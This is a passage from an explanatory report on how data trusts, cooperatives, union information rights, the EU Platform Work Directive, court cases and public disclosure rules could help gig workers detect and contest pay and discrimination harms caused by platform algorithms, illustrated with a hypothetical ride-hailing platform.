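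Jersey, an island with a large trust industry, has reached a similar practical conclusion. The Government of Jersey's consultation response, *Proposed amendments to the Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984* (2025), reports a general view that data trusts are already possible because contractual and other rights can count as the trust's property. Some respondents still wanted a new category of property. The government decided to change nothing until the law commissions of Jersey and of England and Wales had finished their work, and it was also watching a British bill on digital assets. That bill became law in December 2025, but it leaves the courts to decide which digital assets are property.

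Delegation is the more serious obstacle. Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets a non-profit complain or sue on a person's behalf, does not mention access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that legislators would have to change the law before a trustee could take over those rights. They think such a national law would probably be compatible with EU law, because it would not add to companies' obligations.

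Worker Info Exchange has managed without such a law by acting as the drivers' agent, with their signed authorisation. An agent can collect records, but the driver keeps the right and can cancel the authorisation. A trustee would need more authority than an agent has to make a binding promise for everyone, such as a promise that no member would demand erasure during a study.

The rights also give trustees less bargaining power than the theory suggests. Delacroix and Lawrence say a trust must be able to withdraw data from a company whose conduct it disapproves of, but they acknowledge that the GDPR allows erasure only in certain circumstances. The imaginary platform needs trip records to pay its drivers, so it could keep those records even if the trustees objected. The drivers could stop producing new records only by going on strike, which they could do without a trust.

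### Cooperatives and intermediaries in EU law

EU law does not define a data trust. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates "data intermediation services", which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. A provider must notify a national authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests, a duty close to a trustee's.

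A data cooperative is an intermediary that belongs to its members. The act allows individuals, one-person businesses and small companies to form one, so drivers could use one whether or not they are employees. The cooperative can advise its members and negotiate terms for them, but each member still decides whether to consent. The act's preamble adds that rights under the GDPR are personal and that people cannot waive them, which makes it difficult to transfer them permanently to a trustee.

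The two forms also differ in who decides. Independent trustees run a trust under court supervision, whereas members run a cooperative, usually by voting. In a cooperative of all 1,000 drivers, the 800 day drivers could outvote the night shift every time. The difference becomes small if the terms of a trust require the trustees to consult members constantly.

The proposed Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act, move a lighter version of its rules into another law, and make registration voluntary for intermediaries. The current act remains in force until the Parliament and the member states agree on the proposal. It did not govern any of the pilots, which all took place in Britain or Jersey.

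### Three designs for sharing data

The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran the first three pilots between December 2018 and March 2019, with British government funding. It defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", without mentioning the pooling of people's rights.

The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the three pilots. One, with the conservation network WILDLABS, looked at sharing images and sound recorded in the wild, in the hope of eventually reducing illegal trade in animals. Another, with the non-profit WRAP, focused on food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, explored whether data on energy use, parking spaces and electric car charging bays could improve public services.

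In each case, most of the data would have come from organisations or equipment. The pilots produced designs and recommendations, but none of the three had become a working trust when the programme ended. The ODI reported huge demand for data trusts around the world. Its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, said that pilots such as the wildlife one needed funding to move to the next phase, according to UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*.

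The government had economic reasons for funding the pilots. London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019) based the case for public support on productivity and the development of AI. On this view, the problem is that organisations share too little data, and a trust reassures them so that they share more. A trust for the day drivers would address the opposite problem, since the platform already has all the data and uses it against them.

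Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, which summarises how the three pilots approached decisions, suggests that a trust may be most valuable when there are many providers of data, many possible uses and different views about them. Drivers on two shifts meet all three conditions, but the pilots never had to settle a dispute in which one group of members stood to lose money to another.

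### Brixham and Born in Scotland

The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme led from Cambridge and Birmingham, came closer to the original theory. It describes a trust as a way for individuals to pool the data rights they already have (Data Trusts Initiative, 2021). A donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation paid for the programme, which chose its first pilots in 2022.

One pilot was in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon. Gardner (2022) reported at the launch that the organisers planned to ask residents how data could help with the local environment, health, wellbeing and net zero targets. The other pilot involved Born in Scotland, a study designed to follow babies born in the 2020s. According to the University of Warwick's *Born In Scotland Data Trust*, the researchers worked with the University of Edinburgh and the Association for Young People's Health to find out how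 the ideas behind data trusts could work in practice.

ML@CL's *AutoAI research published at CAIN 2022* (2022), from the Cambridge machine learning group involved in the programme, says the Initiative's pilots should in the long term help society manage the harms that new uses of data can create. Born in Scotland also aimed to tackle economic and health inequalities, which researchers can only measure by comparing groups. But the trust's role was to look after the data, and other people would have had to act on the study's findings.

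The pilots progressed slowly. In January 2023, the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* still described the Brixham pilot as "working to empower" the town and the Born in Scotland pilot as building its infrastructure. It is unclear whether either has since taken charge of anyone's data.

### Why a million patients opted out

The Initiative's third pilot grew out of public opposition to a health data scheme. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then managed health data in England, announced that it would collect patients' records from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who keep the most detailed records. It would replace names with codes and let researchers and planners use the data. Patients who did nothing would count as having agreed. Within about a month more than a million people had opted out, and NHS Digital postponed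 the scheme.

The plan covered about 55 million people, according to Aapti Institute and Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), so roughly 2 per cent had refused. Losing their records would have made little difference to most research. The refusals worked without trustees because the scheme depended on public confidence. Patients also had an advantage over the day drivers, because NHS Digital had announced its plan and they did not have to discover it from their own records.

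In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025) examined what had discouraged people from sharing their health data and whether a data trust would help. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people, and held two online focus groups with 22 participants. About half of those chosen for the focus groups had opted out of data sharing or said they would have.

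Hardly anyone objected to medical research. Many participants were glad to help the NHS, but they distrusted how the scheme had been introduced, which one compared to "a thief coming into the house". An earlier plan to share GP records, care.data, had failed. Participants feared creeping privatisation and disliked the idea of companies profiting from their records. They also wanted to know who would use the data and to have some control over it.

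The focus group participants generally liked the idea of a trust, especially one with mostly patients on its board. Some worried that it would become another "little silo" or have "a compliant board of trustees". The focus groups could not test whether a trust would have changed the minds of a million people, because the researchers never set one up for anyone to join. At least ten participants worked, trained or volunteered in health and care or related fields, so they were better informed than most patients. Participants' objections mainly concerned companies and secrecy, and a trust that gave drug companies access on generous terms would probably not have won them over.

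Redhead and colleagues recommend a charity whose members, including patients and doctors, could elect trustees and in some circumstances remove them. English law requires a charity to benefit the public, so its beneficiaries would be everyone who uses the NHS, not only the patients who contributed records. This suits research well, because GP records can reveal side effects that no single patient could link to a drug, so sharing them can help detect population-level harm. But a duty to the whole public departs from the loyalty to members that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind, and such a charity could hardly take one group's side in a dispute over money.

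Having patients on a board does not guarantee them influence, either. Milne, Sorbie and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*, looked at how biobanks, which store samples for research, involve the public. In Michigan, a trust that manages blood spots taken from newborns has a community board that meets twice a year to give advice. They found few published details of what difference the board had made.

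### Cyclists in Jersey

Jersey's LifeCycle pilot went furthest. It ran as a real trust under Jersey law from 1 March 2023 to 13 December 2024. Digital Jersey, the agency that led the project, reports in its case study *LifeCycle Data Trust* that the trustee lent cyclists bike lights with sensors, and that the cyclists used an app to log journeys whenever they wished. The trust's purposes were to build a database on local cycling and to encourage people to cycle.

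According to the case study, 296 cyclists rode more than 140,000 kilometres and submitted over 1,000 reports. An analytics company turned the journeys into five sets of findings, and the trustee gave the government's infrastructure department and the parish of St Helier access to them. Both used the findings to plan infrastructure, and the department also used them to analyse road safety. When the trust closed, as planned, the organisers deleted all the raw data.

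Digital Jersey's *Jersey continues to break new ground through innovative data trust concept* (2025) gives a different total, 650 cyclists over 17 months, and does not explain the discrepancy. The case study's figure is probably more reliable because the case study is more detailed.

LifeCycle found a harm that showed up only when many people's records were combined. Cyclists reported so many cars passing too close that Digital Jersey singled out three main roads for further action, and the people who received the findings had the power to change those roads. However, the map shows where riders reported close passes, and busy routes will collect more reports even if they are no more dangerous per journey.

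A privacy safeguard also made it difficult to compare women's and men's routes. The published maps left out any route with fewer than five cyclists. The group had about 112 women (38 per cent) and 184 men. If 3 per cent of each sex used a particular lane, that would be five or six men but only three or four women, so the lane would tend to appear on the men's map and not on the women's. According to the case study, women's apparent preference for main roads could reflect fewer recorded journeys. The raw data no longer exists, so nobody can check. A trust preparing a claim for lost pay would have to keep its members' records for years.

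In August 2025, Digital Jersey announced that the Southampton Biomedical Research Centre had established the next Jersey trust, the Roberta Trust, to support research into recurring pregnancy loss. The professional services company JTC was to be its trustee, and the trust was expected to collect non-clinical data over the following year. Its organisers hope it will become a model for involving communities in healthcare.

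The pilots differ in how close they came to detecting or contesting a harm.

| Pilot | Harm it might help to detect | Any means of contesting it |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, 2019 | Illegal trade in animals | None |
| Food waste, 2019 | Waste | None |
| Greenwich, 2019 | None in particular | None |
| Brixham | None in particular | None |
| Born in Scotland | Inequalities in health and income | None beyond publishing research |
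| General Practice | Side effects and poor care, if researchers looked for them | Members could remove trustees, but not challenge the NHS |
| LifeCycle | Dangerous roads | Findings given to the authorities responsible |
| Roberta | Gaps in support after pregnancy loss | None beyond publishing research |

None of the pilots involved confronting a company over its algorithm. All had willing partners, and the organisations that received the data wanted much the same things as the people who supplied it.

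### Drivers who want different things

Worker Info Exchange had more combative plans. Its main objective, according to its entry in the EU's register of lobbyists (reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Worker Info Exchange*), is to help workers and unions set up data trusts to build collective power. In 2021, Planetizen's *Gig Workers Demand Data Transparency* reported that Uber drivers in London were already pooling their data in a worker-owned trust.

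The organisation has since done much of what a trust is supposed to do. It looked after the files behind the Uber audit, and a related foundation in Amsterdam is suing over dynamic pay. Signed authorisations were enough to collect the files, and Dutch law on collective actions allows the foundation to sue. Neither effort required drivers to transfer their rights to a trustee.

Drivers may not want a single trust. In *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’*, Stein, Vizgirda and colleagues (2023) asked 11 platform workers in Britain and the United States to design their own data institutions. In individual online sessions, the workers rearranged the categories of data that Uber holds on drivers, invented measures they would find useful, such as average pay per hour, and decided who should have access to which data. They then described an organisation that could run the system they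 had designed.

Their designs often contradicted one another. Some workers trusted unions to look after the data and others did not. One British driver thought pay information was so important that everyone should share it. An American courier preferred to keep what he had worked out about the pay formula to himself, because he would lose his advantage if every driver had the data. Another courier pointed out that if everybody learned the best hours to work, those hours would soon stop being the best. Borrowers face the same problem when too many of them follow the same advice.

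Stein and colleagues conclude that workers need simple tools for setting up their own small organisations, and they argue against handing control to centralised trusts. The study supports the first point better than the second. Its sample of eleven people is too small to show how common each view is. The researchers met participants one at a time so that pressure to agree would not hide their differences, but this meant the study could not show whether drivers would reach a compromise if they talked to each other. Small separate groups would also make it harder to compare day drivers with night drivers.

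The disagreement is also mostly about live information, such as where the best-paid work is tonight, which drivers have good reason to keep from competitors. Last year's pay records are much less valuable to a rival, and researchers need them to find a change in the pay formula. A trust that accepted only old records and published only averages might attract some drivers who would refuse to share current data.

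### Members, money and an unwilling company

New data institutions face what Stein and colleagues call the "cold start" problem, in which people have little reason to join until many others have. LifeCycle could offer free bike lights as an incentive. The researchers struggled even to find volunteers for their study. They advertised in worker forums and contacted 17 unions and advocacy groups. Of the 65 people who responded, they interviewed 13 and then excluded two whose platform work they could not confirm.

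Several projects try to solve this by giving workers something useful straight away. *Gig2Gether* (2025) describes a prototype that lets people track their work and share experiences and statistics with others. Sixteen workers on three kinds of platform tested it. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative owned by drivers, analysed members' data to help them earn more. It also hoped to sell information to cities. Its co-founder Hays Witt says in the Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* that cities need data on gig work but can't get it.

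Sales were disappointing. Hirsh's *Data is never neutral* quotes a press report which found that only one city agency, in San Francisco, had paid. It paid $45,700, which would not cover a small team for a year.

LifeCycle shows why the costs are high. Fourteen organisations took part, one for every 21 cyclists. They included the trustee, lawyers, and advisers on data protection and cyber security. A charity for GP records could charge researchers for access or ask members for a subscription. But drug companies would be most able to pay, and many patients opposed their involvement. Any trust funded by selling access has a reason to share more than its members would like, and its trustees would need another source of money to avoid that pressure.

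None of the pilots faced a company that refused to cooperate. When Shipt's delivery workers pooled their screenshots, data from 213 of them showed that the new algorithm had cut pay for 40 per cent of that group. Shipt disputed this without further explanation, according to the Internet Health Report. Trustees could have made the same calculation and received the same reply. They would have had a duty to pursue the matter, but no extra power to make the company open its records.

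A trust can use only the rights that its members already have, and their rights under the GDPR do not oblige a platform to negotiate over pay. Calacci and Stein (2023) argue in *From access to understanding* that data protection law fails workers because rules on collecting data at work are now in effect rules on working conditions. If they are right, the day drivers need someone with a right to bargain over the pay formula. Labour law gives that right to unions and works councils, and individual drivers cannot put it into a trust because they do not have it.

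## Rights held by worker representatives, researchers and regulators

Trade unions, works councils (bodies that employees elect to represent them), researchers and public authorities have some rights of their own. They can use these rights to ask how a system treats a whole workforce, which no driver can do with an access request. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), contains the most detailed set of these rights and covers people who get work through apps such as Uber.

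### What platforms have to tell representatives

The directive removes two obstacles that drivers face under Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies to systems that only support a human decision as well as to those that decide alone. It also lists "the pricing of individual assignments" among the decisions that significantly affect workers, so a platform would struggle to argue that the effect of each fare is too small to be significant.

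| Article | What workers' representatives receive | Do representatives of the self-employed receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The platform's assessment of the risks its systems pose to workers' data | Yes, to protect personal data |
| 9 | The main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance | Yes, to protect personal data |
| 10 | A part in evaluating, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers | Only the findings |
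| 13 | Consultation before substantial changes, with an expert's help | No |
| 17 | Average hours and income in each country, on request | Yes |

Article 9 would help the day drivers most, because it requires the platform to inform their representatives before making a change that affects working conditions. The representatives would learn that the time of day was about to affect pay, and they could start collecting records. Without that notice, a researcher would need the files of 44 day drivers and a reason to sort them by shift to detect the change.

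Under Article 13, the representatives can bring in an expert of their choice. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one, within reason. An expert who ran the old and new formulas on the same trips would quickly find the whole shift in pay. But the directive doesn't expressly entitle the expert to the trip records, and the platform might argue that one new multiplier is not a "substantial" change. Consultation also doesn't give the representatives a veto, so the platform can go ahead after hearing their objections.

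The rights to consultation and to an expert apply only if the drivers are employees. The directive presumes they are employees if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, and the platform then has to prove otherwise.

The duty to repair a system is narrower than the duty to evaluate it. Under Article 10, a platform has to change or abandon a system if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights. A finding that day drivers lost £5 a week might meet neither condition. Article 7 bans platforms from using these systems to infer a worker's health, ethnic origin or union membership, among other things, but it does not list having children. A platform that cut day pay because most day drivers have children at home would not clearly break that article, although the GDPR might still apply.

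Representatives can go to court to enforce the directive, and the court can order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information. That power could help the day drivers more than any of the reports in the table.

### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counts three countries that had put the directive into law by the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania. Eight others, including Germany and Denmark,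 had not published a draft.

In the other 23 countries, a union generally cannot yet use the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments first. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for delay, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over its late whistleblower law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also fear some countries will weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive. The directive's preamble rules this out, including any weakening of the powers that workers' representatives already have.

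Italy's version of the directive took effect on deadline day. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) explains that an automated decision to deactivate an account is now void, except for security blocks of up to 72 hours. Platforms must correct an algorithm that discriminates or violates rights, and in serious cases switch it off. The usual fine is €3,000 to €10,000, rising to €60,000 if a breach affects at least 50 workers and concerns something like pay or dismissal. The imaginary platform's day drivers lose about four times that maximum every year. Data protection authorities can impose far larger fines, up to the GDPR's limits, but only for breaches of the directive's data protection rules.

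### Spain and Italy before the directive

In May 2021, Spain gave works councils a right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The right applies in every company with a works council, whether or not it is a platform, and covers the algorithms' parameters, rules and instructions. It lets the council learn how a system is meant to work, but does not entitle it to figures on how the system has affected pay or to have the system changed.

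The same Spanish law presumed that delivery riders were employees, but the company Glovo went on treating most of its riders as self-employed for years, and those riders had no works council that could request information about its algorithms. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. Just Eat instead signed a collective agreement with Spain's two largest union confederations in December 2021. The agreement provided for information about algorithms and a joint committee to discuss them.

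Italian unions have tested their rights in court more thoroughly. A 2022 decree required employers to inform both individual workers and the most representative unions about automated systems that manage work. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook from a union that brought many of the cases, summarises the rulings that followed. In March 2023 a court in Palermo ordered Uber Eats to provide the information. In June the same court gave Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, 15 days to disclose how its system assigned orders and scored couriers, including the factors it used and the weight of each. In August a court in Turin also ruled against Foodinho, finding that the documents it had supplied were vague and incomplete.

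The Palermo unions won but did not get the information. In December 2025, almost three years after they had written to Foodinho, the Palermo court found that the company still had not disclosed the weights of the factors in its score or how they interacted. The court did not require the mathematical formula, but it found vague descriptions insufficient because the score affected which shifts a courier could book.

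A union's right to be consulted can sometimes undo a decision for every worker it affects. When Uber Eats left Italy in 2023, it disconnected its riders as if they were independent contractors. A Milan court ordered it to revoke all the terminations and consult the unions before terminating the riders, and largely confirmed the order in March 2024. If a court treated the new pay formula the same way, all 800 day drivers would get their old rate back without having to prove their individual losses. The platform could presumably reintroduce the formula after consulting the unions.

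### A discrimination case without a victim

In November 2023 the Palermo unions also won a discrimination case against Foodinho without naming any courier who had suffered. The company gave each courier an "excellence score", and those with high scores could book shifts before the others. Couriers gained points for making more deliveries over the previous 28 days and for working around dinner time at weekends and on holidays. They lost points for missing a booked shift.

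Foodinho argued that a court could not rule on hypothetical discrimination, and that shifts rarely filled up. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) relied on the same law that had let unions sue Deliveroo in Bologna without identifying any victims. It was enough that Foodinho's rules had a real potential to put some couriers at a disadvantage. Even if only a few shifts filled up, some couriers still missed out on them.

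The company also knew nothing about its couriers' ages, disabilities or families. The judge counted this against the company because it had made couriers compete while ignoring circumstances that affected their ability to compete. He found that rewarding frequent deliveries and work during weekend dinner hours indirectly discriminated against couriers who were older, disabled or caring for relatives. The weekend rule also disadvantaged Jews who keep the Sabbath, and the penalty for missed shifts disadvantaged strikers. He rejected a complaint that facial recognition allowed couriers eight failed attempts in Palermo but 17 in Turin, because couriers in different cities do not compete with one another.

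The unions had contested a population-level harm that nobody had measured, which spared them years of collecting data but limited what they won. The judge ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination, after hearing from the unions, and to pay the unions €40,000 as a deterrent. No courier received compensation, because nobody knew who had lost what. The judge found no legal basis for ordering an assessment of the whole system, and he also refused to impose a daily penalty for delay.

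A pay formula that rewards night work resembles a score that rewards weekend dinner shifts. In Italy, a union could argue that the formula disadvantages drivers who look after children or have a disability, without first counting those drivers. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), from the network of European equality bodies, warns that rules based on workers' availability can discriminate because of existing inequalities. But Foodinho gave the court no business reason for its scoring and claimed that the rules protected the couriers. The imaginary platform could say that it needed more drivers at night, and a court might well accept that.

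### Trip records and pay floors

Public disclosure can reach drivers who have no union. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which FairFare's pooled data influenced, also requires platforms to show drivers what the passenger paid for each trip. On the imaginary platform, if passengers keep paying an average of £13.33 a trip, the day driver's share falls from 75 per cent to 74.25 per cent. Because long and short trips would show the same percentage, she could notice the change within a day, whereas it would take her decades to detect from her weekly earnings. This works only if the share was fixed to begin with. On a platform with dynamic pricing, the share already varies from trip to trip, so she would again need other drivers' records.

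Some cities publish the records themselves. Chicago has released data on ride-hailing trips since 2019, with rounded times and fares but nothing on drivers' pay. New York City's taxi regulator publishes the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip, without identifying the driver. Records like New York's would expose the new formula quickly. The 800 day drivers make 40,000 trips a week. If pay per trip has a standard deviation of £5, the standard error of a comparison between one week before the change and one week after is

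$$5\sqrt{\frac{2}{40{,}000}} \approx £0.035$$

The loss of 10p a trip is nearly three times that. A researcher who compared trips of the same length would need even fewer.

New York's regulator can also act on what it finds. In 2018 the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich used company data that the regulator had collected to show that 85 per cent of the city's app drivers earned less than a proposed standard of $17.22 an hour after expenses. The regulator introduced minimum pay rates the next year. These rise when drivers spend more time without a passenger, so the companies bear some of the cost of waiting. In 2024 Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times, which reduced the waiting time that counted. A minimum might not help the day drivers either, if £495 a week was still above it.

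### Researchers and the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national authority the right to demand internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can demand this data to study "systemic risks" created by these services, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The companies must also assess these risks themselves every year and pay for independent audits.

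The detailed rules for such requests took effect only in October 2025, so there has been little time for findings. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which an older part of the same article covers.

This right fits the case of the woman who never saw a job advertisement. A researcher with data from a large social network could compare the advertisements that men and women received, and would not need to recruit any of them. The researcher could not order the network to stop, but the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The act would not help the day drivers. Their platform is far too small, and ride-hailing probably falls outside the act anyway, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber's service is transport.

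### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year and to publish a summary of the results. The summary gives an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A rejected applicant could read this on the employer's website, while the individual methods would require about 860 applicants from each group.

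In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

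Enforcement has also been weak. The city department responsible mostly waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller examined the same companies and reported at least 17 potential violations in December 2025.

The law also sets no minimum ratio for employers. It requires no figures on age or disability, so an audit could not have confirmed two of Derek Mobley's three complaints against Workday. An applicant who finds a ratio of 0.5 has evidence of harm, but she must sue under discrimination law to act on it.

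### Authorities that can look inside

Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from a company, audit it and enter its premises, so they do not have to rely on what it publishes. They can also order the company to stop using data in a particular way.

Italy's authority has used these powers twice against Foodinho. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million over its scoring of couriers and ordered it to assess the system's effects and guarantee human intervention. In 2024, three years after that order, it fined the company another €5 million, partly because couriers still could not contest automated decisions.

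A data protection authority also needs a breach of data protection law before it can take enforcement action. It could demand all 1,000 drivers' pay records, find within an hour that pay had shifted from day drivers to night drivers, and still conclude that the platform had processed the data lawfully. The Platform Work Directive requires data protection and labour authorities to cooperate, which should help when a harm falls partly within each authority's remit. But a lawful pay formula that causes such a shift may fall outside both remits.

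The US government has largely withdrawn from disparate impact cases, which depend on comparing groups. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allowed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had brought the case against iTutorGroup, then decided to close workers' complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, so the president cannot abolish it there, and workers can still sue. But the change makes discrimination harder to detect as well as to contest, because the commission could demand an employer's records during an investigation, whereas private claimants usually have to get a case past the first stage before a court will order disclosure.

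### Which figures would show the loss

The value of a disclosure to the day drivers depends almost entirely on how the figures are broken down.

| Figure | Before | After | Does it show the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly income of all drivers (Article 17) | £500 | £500 | No |
| Women's average pay as a share of men's, if 320 of 340 women work by day | 100% | 98.9% | Only a small gap between the sexes |
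| Driver's share of a daytime fare (Colorado) | 75% | 74.25% | Yes, but not the gain at night |
| Average pay per trip by hour (New York) | £10 at all hours | £9.90 by day, £10.40 by night | Yes |

The second row would easily pass a four-fifths test, although 800 people lost money. The first row is the only pay statistic the directive guarantees, and the company can report it truthfully. Article 17 also lets representatives ask for further details, and the platform must give a "substantiated reply". Representatives could request averages by shift, but a reasoned refusal might count as a reply.

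Even the "relative importance" of each factor under Article 9 leaves room for choice. One common measure is the share of the variation in pay that a factor explains. Day and night trips now differ by 50p on average, and 80 per cent of trips are by day. With the same standard deviation of £5, the hour explains

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.50^2}{5^2} = 0.0016$$

or less than 0.2 per cent of the variation. The platform could truthfully tell the union that distance and time determine almost everything and that the hour hardly matters. The union would do better to ask for average pay by hour under both formulas.

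### Secrets, privacy and who speaks for the drivers

Companies object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The objection has some force for fraud detection, because cheats could use the rules to avoid being caught. It is much weaker for outcomes such as average pay by hour, which reveals no code and most of which a rival could learn by asking a few drivers. NIdiL CGIL's handbook says the Italian courts held that secrecy cannot defeat fundamental rights. Sgroi (2023), in *Rivendicazioni sindacali e nuovi diritti*, describes the Palermo decree of June 2023 more cautiously, as leaving in place an exception for protected information, which the government had added to the law a few weeks earlier. Having a judge examine the confidential material under protective measures, as the directive allows, seems better than full secrecy or full disclosure.

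Disclosure can also harm the people whose data is released. In 2014 New York released records of 173 million taxi trips with scrambled licence numbers, and a programmer unscrambled them within hours, which made it possible to work out individual drivers' incomes. Publishing averages is safer, and differential privacy can protect drivers further by adding random noise. Suppose weekly pay never exceeds £1,000 and the platform publishes an average for the 800 day drivers. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the noise would shift the published figure by £12.50 on average and could easily hide a loss of £5. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the average shift would be £1.25 and the loss would probably remain visible. If the company chooses the setting, it could pick the stronger one to hide the loss and justify it as privacy protection.

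A union may also have few members among the workers it represents. Foodinho pointed out that only eight of its Palermo couriers belonged to one of the three unions suing it, and none to the other two. The Tribunale di Palermo replied that a union's capacity to defend a wide group of workers, members or not, mattered more than its local membership. This reasoning lets unions use group rights where workers are hard to organise, but it also lets them act for couriers who never chose them.

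A platform could satisfy a duty to consult by choosing whom to consult, unless the union it consults must have an organised presence among its workers. In 2020 the Italian delivery platforms signed a national agreement with a small union, UGL, and Deliveroo told its riders to accept the new terms or leave. In 2021 a court in Florence found that UGL had no organised presence among the riders, declared the terminations ineffective and ordered Deliveroo to stop applying the agreement.

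A representative union would still have members on both shifts of the imaginary platform. But it could ask the platform to keep the night drivers' extra £20 and restore the day drivers' £5, which a court deciding between the old formula and the new one would be unlikely to order. Doing both would cost the platform £4,000 a week, or 0.8 per cent of its wage bill. The platform could refuse, and the union would then need enough members willing to strike.
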